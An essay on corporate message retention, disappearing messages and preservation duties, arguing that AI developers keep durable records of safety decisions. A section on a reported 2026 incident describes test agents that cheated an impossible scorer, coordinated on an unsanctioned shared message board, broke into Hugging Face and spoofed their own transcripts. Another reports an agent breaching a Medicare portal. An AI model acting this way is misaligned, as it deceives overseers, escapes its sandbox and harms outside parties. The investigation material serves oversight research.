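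In a motion filed on April 25, 2024, the FTC (2024) asked the court to make Amazon hand over its preservation notices and its instructions to staff about Signal. It said senior leaders had "avoided the need to talk carefully by destroying the records of their messages." In a later brief, quoted by GRIP, a news site owned by a company that sells message archiving, the FTC said some executives had set messages to disappear in as little as ten seconds. It also complained that "raw notes" of important meetings were missing.

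Amazon disputes this account. It has called the suit meritless, Fortune (2024) reported, and according to GeekWire it told the court that it had given executives "explicit instructions" on how to turn off disappearing messages. The FTC replies that these instructions came too late, because Amazon did not tell employees to preserve Signal messages until more than 15 months after it knew of the investigation. Amazon says it learned only in the summer of 2020 that employees were using Signal. Legal Dive reports that the FTC finds this implausible because Zapolsky had been using Signal since 2019.

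The two sides also disagree about what was in the messages. The FTC's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion to Compel Documents Related to Spoliation* (2024) quotes Amazon's position that there is "no evidence" its staff discussed the disputed business practices on Signal. The FTC calls this unbelievable, because the people who designed those practices were using Signal to talk about Amazon's business throughout the investigation. It has argued that the lack of surviving messages on substantive matters is a strong sign that such messages disappeared.

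That lack proves little by itself, since the phones would look much the same if the executives had kept sensitive business off Signal. The timing of the preservation notices is better evidence because it bears on what Amazon did once it knew of its duty to preserve records, which helps explain why the FTC asked for the notices. But the notices can't show what the messages said. In a statement carried by GRIP, Amazon spokesperson Tim Doyle responded to the later brief by saying that the FTC already had a complete picture.

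If the FTC's account is correct, the case also exposes a weakness in the enforcers' remedy, because a company can keep every message on its approved system and still have no record of a decision that its leaders discussed elsewhere. Google could have saved its chats by changing a setting on its own server, but Signal users turn on disappearing messages themselves, and their employer's administrators have no equivalent setting. Almost three years after the first preservation letters, Amazon told employees to move to Wickr, where it could save messages centrally for people under a hold. The FTC alleges that executives kept using Signal's disappearing messages anyway.

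### Enforcement policy in 2025 and 2026

The main documents remained in place, at least formally, after the change of administration in January 2025. The FTC still listed its January 2024 blog post, *Slack, Google Chats, and other Collaborative Messaging Platforms*, on its website in September 2026. The Justice Department has moved its version of the joint announcement, *Justice Department and the FTC Update Guidance that Reinforces Parties’ Preservation Obligations*, to a web archive, with a notice that the information may be outdated. The notice looks like standard wording for archived pages, and archiving a press release does not withdraw the policy it announced.

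Fredricks, Sheerin and York (2025), in *Antitrust Division Updates Its Corporate Compliance Guidance for Criminal Investigations*, noted one reason to expect continuity, which is that the November 2024 guidance largely followed the structure of the 2019 version, issued during President Trump's first term. But they listed ephemeral messaging among the additions, so the similar structure is little evidence of whether the new leadership cares about it.

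Officials can quietly soften this policy by asking fewer questions about deletion settings or giving a company full credit despite poor answers, and outsiders would rarely find out. But they cannot repeal section 1519, which Congress passed, or the duty to preserve evidence, which comes from the courts. Private litigants can also enforce that duty. Epic and its fellow plaintiffs raised Google's missing chats in court more than a year before the Justice Department asked for sanctions.

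## The case for deleting messages: privacy, security and cost

Epic's complaint about missing chats led Google to explain in court why it deleted them. At a January 2023 hearing, Genaro Lopez, Google's information governance lead, said the policy was meant to protect privacy, cut storage costs, guard against cyberattacks and help employees work efficiently (Donato, 2023, *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation*). He also said he knew of no study of how expensive or burdensome it would be to preserve the chats, even for that one case.

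All four are ordinary reasons to delete messages, and Donato did not object to the 24-hour setting itself. He wrote that Google was "perfectly free" to run a messaging service with any retention period it liked, and that the issue was what it did after Epic sued. Defending a short default in ordinary times is therefore separate from, and much easier than, defending the decision to leave it running during a lawsuit.

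### Data minimization as law

Data minimization means collecting and keeping no more personal data than a purpose requires. It is a legal duty under Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for its purpose, and Article 5(1)(e) forbids keeping it in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Principles of Data Protection*, says this means limiting storage periods "to a strict minimum." Penalties can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's global revenue, whichever is greater. In 2019, Berlin's privacy regulator fined Deutsche Wohnen, a real estate company, €14.5 million in a case about "data graveyards" of old private data.

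Workplace chat contains a lot of personal data. Lopez said Google's employees typically used it for quick questions and for sensitive topics such as births and promotions. Donato found that they also routinely used it for substantive business, but the chats still contained personal data. One thread may mention both a colleague's medical leave and a failed safety test. The Sedona Conference says automatic deletion makes it easier for a company to answer people who ask what data it holds on them, because there is less to search. It also links ephemeral messaging to "privacy by design," the idea that a system should protect people without their having to do anything. Google's history-off default fits that description.

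However, Article 5 does not set a period of 24 hours or any other length. How long a company may keep a message depends on its purpose for keeping it, and the European Commission's *Principles of personal data processing under the GDPR* explains that a company must tell people the purpose when it obtains their data. If an AI developer tells its staff that it keeps project chats so that engineers can look up past decisions and the company can answer legal claims, it can defend a longer period than if it says chat is for everyday logistics. Under Article 5(2), the company must also be able to show that it complies, so it needs a reason for whatever period it picks.

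Minimization also applies only to personal data. An engineer's name on a warning is personal data, but the failure rate she reports is not. The storage limit covers only data that identifies people, so a company could remove the names and keep the warning. A later investigator would then learn what the company knew but not who knew it, though in a small team someone could probably guess the author. The same article requires protection against "accidental loss, destruction or damage," which weakens the use of the GDPR as a general argument for deletion.

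In the United States, much of the pressure to delete comes from the cost of a data breach. According to The Sedona Conference, California's Consumer Privacy Act, as it stood in 2021, let residents ask companies to delete their data. It also let them sue after a breach for $100 to $750 each per incident, or for their actual damages if those were higher. At $100 each, a breach affecting a million Californians could cost a company $100 million. Another California law generally added to companies' duties when it took effect in January 2023.

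The FTC has also ordered individual companies to set deletion schedules. It accused Blackbaud, a software company, of waiting nearly two months to tell customers about a data breach and then misleading people about how much the thieves had taken. In May 2024, the agency announced a final order requiring Blackbaud to delete data it no longer needs to provide its products or services (FTC, 2024). The order also gave the company 90 days to publish a retention schedule for customers' backup files. The schedule must state the purpose of keeping the data, the specific business need and a set time for deletion, and Blackbaud may not keep any of the data indefinitely. ZwillGen, a law firm, wrote that public schedules were "fast becoming a new standard" in the agency's orders and cited another order against InMarket.

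The FTC's complaint against Blackbaud is dated February 1, 2024, six days after the FTC and the Justice Department announced their new wording on preserving chats. The two actions are consistent, because Blackbaud's retention schedule covers customer data rather than staff chat, and a litigation hold can suspend any schedule.

A company might still argue that European privacy law obliges it to keep deleting messages during an American lawsuit. The Sedona Conference suggests that courts consider relaxing preservation requirements where a company uses ephemeral messaging to comply with data protection laws across borders. But the cases it cites give a company little support. In a 2020 ruling about Mercedes-Benz emissions, a court held that the GDPR did not excuse the defendants from handing over employees' names, job titles and other details. The court thought a protective order, which restricts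 who may see the material, would be enough. In 2018, another court declined to make a company immediately hand over documents stored in France without going through the Hague Convention, a treaty on gathering evidence abroad. Both disputes were about handing over documents that still existed, which a judge can postpone while the lawyers argue about privacy, whereas a judge can't undo a deletion.

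### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

The strongest recent example of forced retention reducing users' privacy is a 2025 federal court order to OpenAI. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, alleging that they used its articles without permission to train AI models. The court told OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted," including conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to delete and those in "Temporary Chat," a mode that keeps a conversation out of the user's history. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would appeal.

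In *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted*, Torek (2025), a lawyer who works on technology safety at the National Network to End Domestic Violence, objected on behalf of survivors of domestic violence or stalking. She pointed out that a survivor may ask a chatbot how to get a restraining order, or whether an abuser can see her phone records, and then delete the conversation for her safety. The court had overridden that choice in a copyright dispute unrelated to her. Torek also worried that logs stored apart from a company's routine data might be less protected against theft and misuse.

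An abuser could read a preserved conversation only if someone stole it or a court ordered its release. Still, the user bears that risk without having agreed to it, which is a good reason for a court to look for a way to preserve less, such as a random sample or logs without account details. Whether that would be enough depends on what the plaintiff needs to prove.

The case offers less support for deleting a company's own deliberations. Torek herself distinguished the order from "a typical litigation hold on internal business records." ChatGPT's users were outsiders to the lawsuit, whereas a sued company's employees write about its business on its system, and their messages may show what the company knew. An AI developer could, without contradiction, delete users' conversations within days and keep its own safety discussions for years.

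Lawsuits over what a chatbot told someone are harder, because the user's conversation is the main evidence. Torek mentions one against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. A selective hold would help, since the company could preserve that user's conversations without preserving everyone's.

### What deletion adds to encryption

Deleting old messages leaves less for hackers to steal. In a statement on the Blackbaud case, FTC commissioners said that keeping consumer data indefinitely "can lure hackers and magnify the harms stemming from a breach." They said Blackbaud had made its breach worse by failing to delete data it no longer needed. Company chats carry the same risk. The Sedona Conference quotes Gennie Gebhart's 2019 warning in the *New York Times* that Slack stored everything by default without end-to-end encryption, so Slack could read it, police could request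 it and hackers could steal it. At an AI developer, old chats might include unreleased research or a working method for getting around a model's safeguards.

Encryption would address part of this concern by protecting messages from someone who intercepts them or steals a disk, but an intruder who logs in with an employee's password can still see whatever the employee can. Deletion reduces how much that intruder finds. If staff send about the same number of messages each day, someone who gets into an account for an hour finds roughly 30 times as many under a 30-day default as under a 24-hour one. Neither encryption nor access limits fully replace this advantage of a very short default.

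A company can preserve messages for a lawsuit and still limit what an intruder could find. The server can copy the messages of people under a legal hold into a separate encrypted archive that only a few lawyers and administrators can open, while the ordinary chat system keeps deleting its copies. An intruder with an employee's password would then find no more than before. The archive would itself be an attractive target, so some risk remains. But Google already accepted that risk for email, which it saved automatically for everyone under a hold. Donato found that Google had not assessed the cost, or any other factor that might have justified the difference, before choosing not to do the same for chat.

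Security teams need a separate channel for responding to an attack when the intruder may be reading the company's email. The Sedona Conference calls ephemeral messaging "ideal" for this because it is fast and secure and, in its view, makes the team more open. But most of the protection from the intruder comes from using a separate, encrypted channel rather than from deleting the messages. And if an AI system caused the incident, those messages could be the best evidence of when engineers understood what was happening and what they did about it.

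### Storage, review and employees' time

Google had weak support for its argument about cost. It initially told the court that it could not change the chat history setting for individual custodians, and Donato found this was not truthful.

Text takes up very little storage space. If each of the 383 employees under the hold in the Epic case by February 2023 sent 200 one-kilobyte messages on each of 250 working days a year, a year's messages would number about 19 million and take up about 19 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Attachments would add to this, since employees could attach long documents to a chat, but Google stored documents and email for the same people anyway.

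Lawyers' time costs far more than storage. At the same rate, the 40 or so custodians would send 2 million messages a year. If search terms picked out one in a hundred and a lawyer could check 100 an hour, reviewing a year's chats would take 200 hours. A small company might struggle to pay for that, but the expense would hardly have been noticeable in an antitrust case brought by Epic, consumers and 38 states. A company that finds the burden excessive can ask the other side or the judge to narrow the search. Donato noted that Google had every opportunity to raise such concerns from the start and did not.

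The Sedona Conference makes a better argument about cost, which applies before any lawsuit. Companies rarely delete old data, because by then nobody remembers why it exists and someone has to read it to find out whether it matters. It is cheaper to decide at the start that meeting requests and routine replies will disappear and that staff will save anything important elsewhere. This supports a short default retention period for trivial messages. For important messages, it works only if staff actually save them, and several Google employees complained that the company's default had deleted conversations they needed.

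The productivity argument has the same problem. Less clutter may well help people find what matters, and The Sedona Conference says ephemeral tools help large organizations collaborate across locations. But once Google had a duty to preserve messages, leaving employees to choose what to keep created work that automatic preservation would have avoided. Tian Lim, who worked on the Google Play store, testified that he was under so many legal holds that it was "impossible to think that way."

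### When The Sedona Conference would accept disappearing messages

The Sedona Conference's 2021 commentary is meant to help courts tell a legitimate disappearing-message program from an attempt to hide evidence. It is only advisory, but it is the most careful defense of corporate use of these tools, which it supports only under certain conditions.

The company should involve its legal, security, privacy and business teams in choosing an app. It should write down what staff may use the app for, what the risks are and how it will limit them. Acceptable uses might be as narrow as scheduling meetings or might extend to particular kinds of business. The app should be able to suspend deletion for a litigation hold, and if it can't, the company should consider alternatives, possibly including a ban. The company should also train employees, audit what they do in practice and consider forbidding consumer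 apps for one-off business conversations. In heavily regulated industries, the risks may outweigh the benefits.

If a company meets these conditions, the commentary says, courts and regulators may treat its program as reasonable and in good faith unless other circumstances suggest otherwise, and they should not assume that the company adopted disappearing messages to avoid its duties. The case law it cites is reasonably favorable to companies. In 2005, the Supreme Court said in a case about the accounting firm Arthur Andersen that document retention policies are "common in business," even though companies create them partly to keep information from others, including the government. In 2011, a federal appeals court said that deletion under a long-standing schedule was relatively unlikely to count as spoliation, even if general concern about lawsuits was one reason for the schedule. A Utah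 court was less accommodating in 2009, saying that a company may design its information practices around its business purposes, but that one of those purposes "must be accountability to third parties."

In other rulings in the commentary, from 2019 and 2020, courts found no breach where two companies had set their instant messaging systems not to retain messages. In another, from 2018, a court penalized a health center that had lost relevant messages from a system it had set to keep them for up to two years. The facts differed, but a company's lawyers could easily conclude that never saving chats is safer than saving them and risking the loss of some.

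The commentary's suggestion most favorable to companies is that a court might treat an ephemeral message like a phone call. Companies have no general duty to record their calls, so on this view they would have no general duty to save every disappearing message, even during a lawsuit. The comparison is reasonable for an app such as Signal, where the company has no copy, but poor for a system like Google's, where the company already had the text on its own server and only had to stop deleting it. The commentary acknowledges that a company that records calls for business reasons must preserve the relevant recordings. It also notes that people can exchange documents and communicate more through ephemeral messaging than by phone, which makes it more useful for misconduct.

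The commentary is also stricter about key custodians, the people who matter most to a case. It says courts may infer "culpable intent" if these custodians start or continue using ephemeral messaging after the duty to preserve begins. Together, these passages would let a company keep its short default retention period for most staff during a lawsuit, but not for the people whose decisions are in dispute. Google would have failed that test because its custodians kept using history-off chats after Epic sued.

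### How to design a policy that satisfies both duties

A company can comply with both privacy law and the duty to preserve if it sets different periods for different records and can stop deletion quickly. The FTC's three requirements for Blackbaud (a purpose, a business need and a time limit) make a useful template, although that order was about customer data. The table applies this template to an imaginary AI developer. The periods are only illustrations, and a real company would need to justify its own.

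| Record | Purpose | Business need | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | Scheduling and quick questions | Checking recent arrangements | 30 days |
| Project chat | Technical and product discussion | Finding out why a team made a choice | 2 years |
| Emergency channel | Responding to a security incident | Reviewing the response | 1 year after the incident |
| Decision records | Approving, delaying or withdrawing a product | Answering for the product while people use it | 5 years after withdrawal |

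The shortest retention period should be longer than the company takes to put a hold in place. Epic sued Google on August 13, 2020, and Google issued its first hold notice in September, at least 19 days later. With a 24-hour default, even a hold that automatically saved every chat would have missed more than two weeks of messages. With a 30-day default, a chat sent on the day of the lawsuit would have lasted until September 12. In the earlier example of the failing safety filter, the engineer's March 8 warning would have lasted until April 7, giving the company four weeks after the lawyer's letter to save it.

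Administrators should apply the hold on the server, because employees may not recognize relevant messages. Jamie Rosenberg, the former Google vice president, did not know whether the contracts at the center of Epic's case were relevant to it. The company should keep the messages themselves. Lim believed he could comply by making sure the substance of a chat reached the right document, but a summary leaves out whatever its author thought unimportant. The company should also tell the other side early what it is and isn't saving, so that a judge can settle any dispute while the messages still exist.

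At a company that is constantly sued, holds can last for years. Google has thousands of employees under a hold at any time, and Rosenberg could not remember being free of one in his last five or six years there. A short default would almost never apply to someone in his position, so the company would need the restricted archive to protect his privacy. It should also record which lawsuit each hold belongs to, so that when a case ends it can delete what it kept only for that case, as the GDPR's storage limit would require for personal data, and keep whatever another hold still covers.

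## The case for a lasting record of AI safety decisions

A retention policy based on a company's business needs can be lawful and still leave outsiders with little evidence of how the company made its decisions. This matters less for most products, because customers can test them and regulators can inspect them. The argument for asking more of AI developers is that outsiders have fewer ways to check their safety decisions, and that harm may appear long after a company has made them.

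In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users in India before OpenAI had released the model. Members of Congress raised the test with OpenAI in 2024, and it came up again in a federal trial in 2026. An email about the test from December 2022 would have been deleted by June 2024 under an 18-month schedule like Google's, unless a litigation hold had preserved it.

Some models never leave the company, so nobody outside can test them. When developers do publish something, it is mostly conclusions. OpenAI releases evaluations of its models and a safety framework, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Readers can learn from such documents how a model scored and which rules the company says it follows, but usually not whether an engineer thought the tests were too weak, or who overruled her.

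This argument applies to any decision that could cause slow, hidden harm, including those about drugs and chemicals. It concerns what developers should do, and existing law requires less, although some recent AI statutes require particular documents. It doesn't imply that a developer must keep every chat, since a good decision record might make most of them unnecessary.

### What a decision record would contain

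The India test is a useful example because several people have tried to reconstruct it. Microsoft ran the test through Bing, its search engine, before a safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the model. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft at first denied this and reversed itself only after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

The accounts differ on who knew about the test. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft went ahead, and nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting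 by Keach Hagey, Altman failed to tell the board. That criticism is fair only if he knew. If he didn't, it remains to be explained who at OpenAI advised Microsoft and why that person did not tell him.

A decision record written at the time could have settled this. It would need at least these entries:

| Entry | What it would cover for the India test |
|---|---|
| Decision | Which version of GPT-4 would go into Bing, for which users and from what date |
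| Decider | Who gave the go-ahead, and what authority they had to do so without the joint board |
| Evidence | Which safety tests someone had run on that version, the results, and which tests were still missing |
| Objections | OpenAI's advice against the test, in the words of the person who gave it, and Microsoft's answer |
| Conditions | What Microsoft would monitor, and what would make it stop |
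| People told | When each executive and director learned of the test, and from whom |
| Corrections | Later changes, each with a date and an author, without erasing the original entry |

The entry on objections is the hardest to reconstruct later. The objector should write it herself, because a manager who has just overruled her is likely to understate the objection, even unintentionally. People should also complete the record before the release, since knowing the outcome could affect what they write.

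Another episode from the same winter suggests that formal records can work. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Only one had been approved. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* relays Farrow's account that this came out when Helen Toner, another director, asked for the documentation. If that is right, ordinary paperwork exposed the discrepancy without a search of chat archives. But a list of approvals would not have shown whether Altman had made a mistake or had meant to mislead the board.

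### What *Musk v. Altman* brought out

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) explains that he accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that lawyers showed the jury emails, diary entries and sometimes embarrassing texts.

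Much of the story was public before the trial. The India test and the disputed approvals had appeared in print, and Toner had explained in 2024 why the board fired Altman in November 2023, five days before he returned. According to Fortune (2024), she said the four directors who voted to remove him could no longer believe what he told them. The trial added private writing from the time and testimony under oath.

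Brockman's personal notes had the clearest effect on the case, because Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted them in her January order sending it to trial. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating over control of OpenAI, Brockman wrote that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked what would "take me to $1B," Fortune (2026) reported. On November 6, he and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," and considered what they might be doing three months later. Musk's lawyers could hardly have shown that contrast from OpenAI's public statements. But the quoted passages are about money and control, and they don't show whether any model was safe.

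The reported evidence about safety reviews depended more on memory. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no." Her testimony would be easy to test if the people involved had put their exchanges in writing, because messages from Altman and the lawyers would show what he claimed and what they had cleared. If they only talked, a court has to choose between their recollections.

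Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication." Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) also notes that Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. A jury might discount her account because of those ties, but it would have less reason to discount a board email from November 2022 making the same complaint.

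The most famous exhibit reveals little about safety. During his brief removal, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were "directionally good or bad," and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). The exchange shows how the crisis felt to the people in it but not what caused it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had set out more of the reasons in a memo for the directors.

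Private notes by Dario Amodei, who later left OpenAI and now runs the rival developer Anthropic, became public through the *New Yorker*. According to Tech Brew, Amodei had pressed for a clause in OpenAI's charter committing the company to stop competing with a rival that came closer to safely building artificial general intelligence, and to help it instead. As Microsoft's 2019 investment closed, he learned that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival. Someone who had read only the charter would not have known that Microsoft's veto might stop OpenAI from keeping this promise.

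Altman rejected the attacks on his honesty. When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI's lawyers got Rosie Campbell, who testified about safety at the company, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

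The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI does not settle whether Altman misled Murati or the board about safety reviews. The nine jurors, whose verdict was advisory, took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict on May 18 and dismissed his claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Bloomberg Law described the case as heading to appeal with its core claims untested. Musk's lawyers used the former executives' testimony to attack Altman's credibility in a dispute over a nonprofit, whereas a safety investigator would have started with the test results and the approvals.

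### How investigators reconstructed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model set up to take actions, such as running commands on a computer. OpenAI let three researchers investigate on its premises. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

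Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw, but some tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the program they expected to score them, and discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

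The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. The investigators traced messages to the agents that had written and read them, then looked at how those agents had reasoned. To check how much they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

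Hugging Face could learn from its own servers what the intruding agents did there, but little about why they did it. From the agents' chains of thought, the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Someone with only the server evidence might reasonably have assumed that they were stealing the answers to the test. The investigators also found that agents had recognized the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway. This matters for prevention because better protection for an answer key would not address an agent's willingness to break into another company's servers.

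Some agents had tampered with the evidence after working out how to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial of the method, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL," but the output was "SPOOFTEST." The investigators found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts. The cases they found were all small, obvious tests, but they could have missed more careful tampering. In every case they saw, the agents' stated reason was to trick the automated scorer, not people.

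The investigation was possible only because the messages still existed. The first message on the main board dates from July 8, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a week after the attack ended. Under a 24-hour rule like Google's old one, every message about the attack would have been deleted by then. By July 19, agents had obtained administrator rights on the system that ran the board, so they might have edited it before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues consider this unlikely but can't rule it out.

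OpenAI also limited the investigators' access. It chose the dates under investigation, June 26 to July 13. The team could ask for data but not retrieve it directly. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents, so the team could not run it. For the first visit, which lasted two days, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then invited the team back twice, for six days in total, and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader search.

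OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of the internal model's training. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

The July agreement did not cover two of the most useful questions: which training runs led to misbehavior, and whether a developer's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR had argued that independent investigators should try to answer both. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

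It also left out most of what people at OpenAI had decided. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, as the test required, and had launched tens of thousands of agents. The agents' logs contain little or nothing about who approved this or whether anyone objected. OpenAI has since disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, two months before the attack. If an employee noticed one of these boards in May or June and warned a colleague, the evidence is more likely to be in staff messages than in an agent's transcript.

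### When OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach

This kind of date is also central to another incident from the same summer. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and texts that the government later tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

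The breach happened early on June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the United States). OpenAI's security team had documented it internally by August 12, after reviewing past agent runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia at an address for public tips. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long," according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

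The whole delay was 83 days. If OpenAI knew nothing about the breach for the first 54 days, until August 12, it needed better monitoring in June and July. For the remaining 29 days, it knew about the breach and had not told the government, which better monitoring wouldn't have fixed.

OpenAI learned of the breach by August 12 at the latest, but it may have learned earlier. If a law gave companies 30 days from discovery to notify a victim, OpenAI would have met the deadline with one day to spare, counting from August 12. But if an analyst had messaged a colleague on August 5 that an agent seemed to have entered a government website, a regulator could argue that the 30 days began then and that the company was six days late. The security team's report might not mention the analyst's message. If the message had disappeared after 24 hours, the company would be the only source for the August 12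 date, and its employees might honestly misremember when they learned of the breach.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologized at an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6 and said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). His statement suggests that OpenAI had some information before it was ready to write, which makes its internal messages from August more relevant.

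The record is far more detailed on the Australian side. OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. on September 10. Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia found the email at 2:12 p.m. the next day, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19. The texts also include concerns that a formal briefing would probably omit. A ministerial staffer suggested informing Australia's AI Safety Institute because "we will get asked when they were advised." The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

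The government released these messages after a senator asked for them, so Parliament can follow its own officials almost hour by hour. But the timeline has little more than one internal date for OpenAI's handling of the breach before September 10.

### How long AI developers keep their messages

OpenAI evidently keeps some agent logs for roughly 11 months or more, since Kwon told the hearing that the company was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025.

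Less is known about OpenAI's staff messages. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes employees discussing safety proposals on Slack, in a channel whose members included the chief scientist. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not approved the use of Signal. Two of the three safety researchers it dismissed say its leaders cited their disappearing Signal messages as a reason. The article does not give a retention period for OpenAI's Slack messages, so they might be kept for a month or indefinitely.

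By November 2024, Google had made saving chats the default across the company. That default probably covers Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, but it is unclear how long DeepMind's saved chats last, or how long Anthropic, Meta and xAI keep staff messages. A court dispute over deletion at xAI does not by itself establish the company's normal schedule. Someone who wanted to know whether one of these companies still had a record of an engineer's objection from last spring would have to ask the company, which could usually decline to answer unless there was a lawsuit or an investigation.

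### The case for formal reports and outside evaluators

Some people would rather rely on formal reports and outside evaluators than on old chats, and the same episodes give them good reasons. A chat is usually a fragment whose meaning depends on a conversation the reader did not hear. Murati's "very bad" became a joke, and Brockman may have been thinking aloud in his notes rather than recording a plan. A report by named people, with evidence attached, is easier to understand and challenge. Toner, for example, needed documentation of the approvals rather than a transcript of how people felt about them.

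Large archives are also hard to use. Wijk and colleagues had far more text than three people could read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents missed data and invented differences between datasets. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident had run on the same model, and the investigators say they can't rule out that the model misled them. OpenAI supplied the roughly $400,000 in computing credits used for the work. A regulator with five years of a developer's staff chats would face some of the same problems and would have more personal data to handle.

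An evaluator inside the company can avoid this by asking questions while people still remember the answers. If the evaluator hears an engineer's objection when she raises it, and can publish it, nobody has to recover her chats three years later. The Wall Street Journal reports that Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems, though not to information about model architectures. OpenAI has run a pilot with embedded researchers from METR and Redwood.

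But the company decides whether a formal report exists. The independent investigation into the allegations that led to Altman's removal ended without a written report, according to Tech Brew. Evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill. The scope of METR's inquiry caused friction at OpenAI. One executive wanted to protect the company's intellectual property, and a researcher worried that METR would get too little access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

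Evaluators also need raw records, partly to correct their own mistakes. On their first visits, Wijk and colleagues thought "PHASEONE," a term that kept appearing on the message board, was a stage of a project. They learned from the larger set of transcripts that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the cheating. An evaluator who reads only a finished decision record has no similar way to discover that its author misunderstood or omitted an objection.

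A developer could therefore keep the project chats behind each major release at least until an outside evaluator has compared them with the decision record. The evaluator would check whether the record includes the people who objected and describes their objections fairly. The developer could then delete routine chats that are not under a litigation hold, but keep the decision record, and any messages the evaluator relied on, for as long as the model might still cause harm.

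## The case for employees who use disappearing messages

An engineer has to be willing to raise an objection before an outside evaluator can hear it, and she may not want her messages about it to last. Her employer can search everything she writes on its chat system, and the executive she is criticizing may be able to ask for the results. If she instead writes to a colleague or a director on Signal with a short deletion timer, nobody can later find the message by opening either person's phone. The timer also protects colleagues she mentions, who may not know she named them.

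Employers reply that disappearing messages also protect leakers. An AI developer's model designs are worth a great deal to its competitors, and a leak can't be undone. An investigator who finds an empty chat can't tell whether it contained a private worry about safety or a stolen design. US enforcers likewise complain that they can't tell what was in companies' deleted messages. A company that ignores its employees' use of Signal may have to explain this to prosecutors later, which gives it another reason to be strict.

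### Sutskever's memo to the directors

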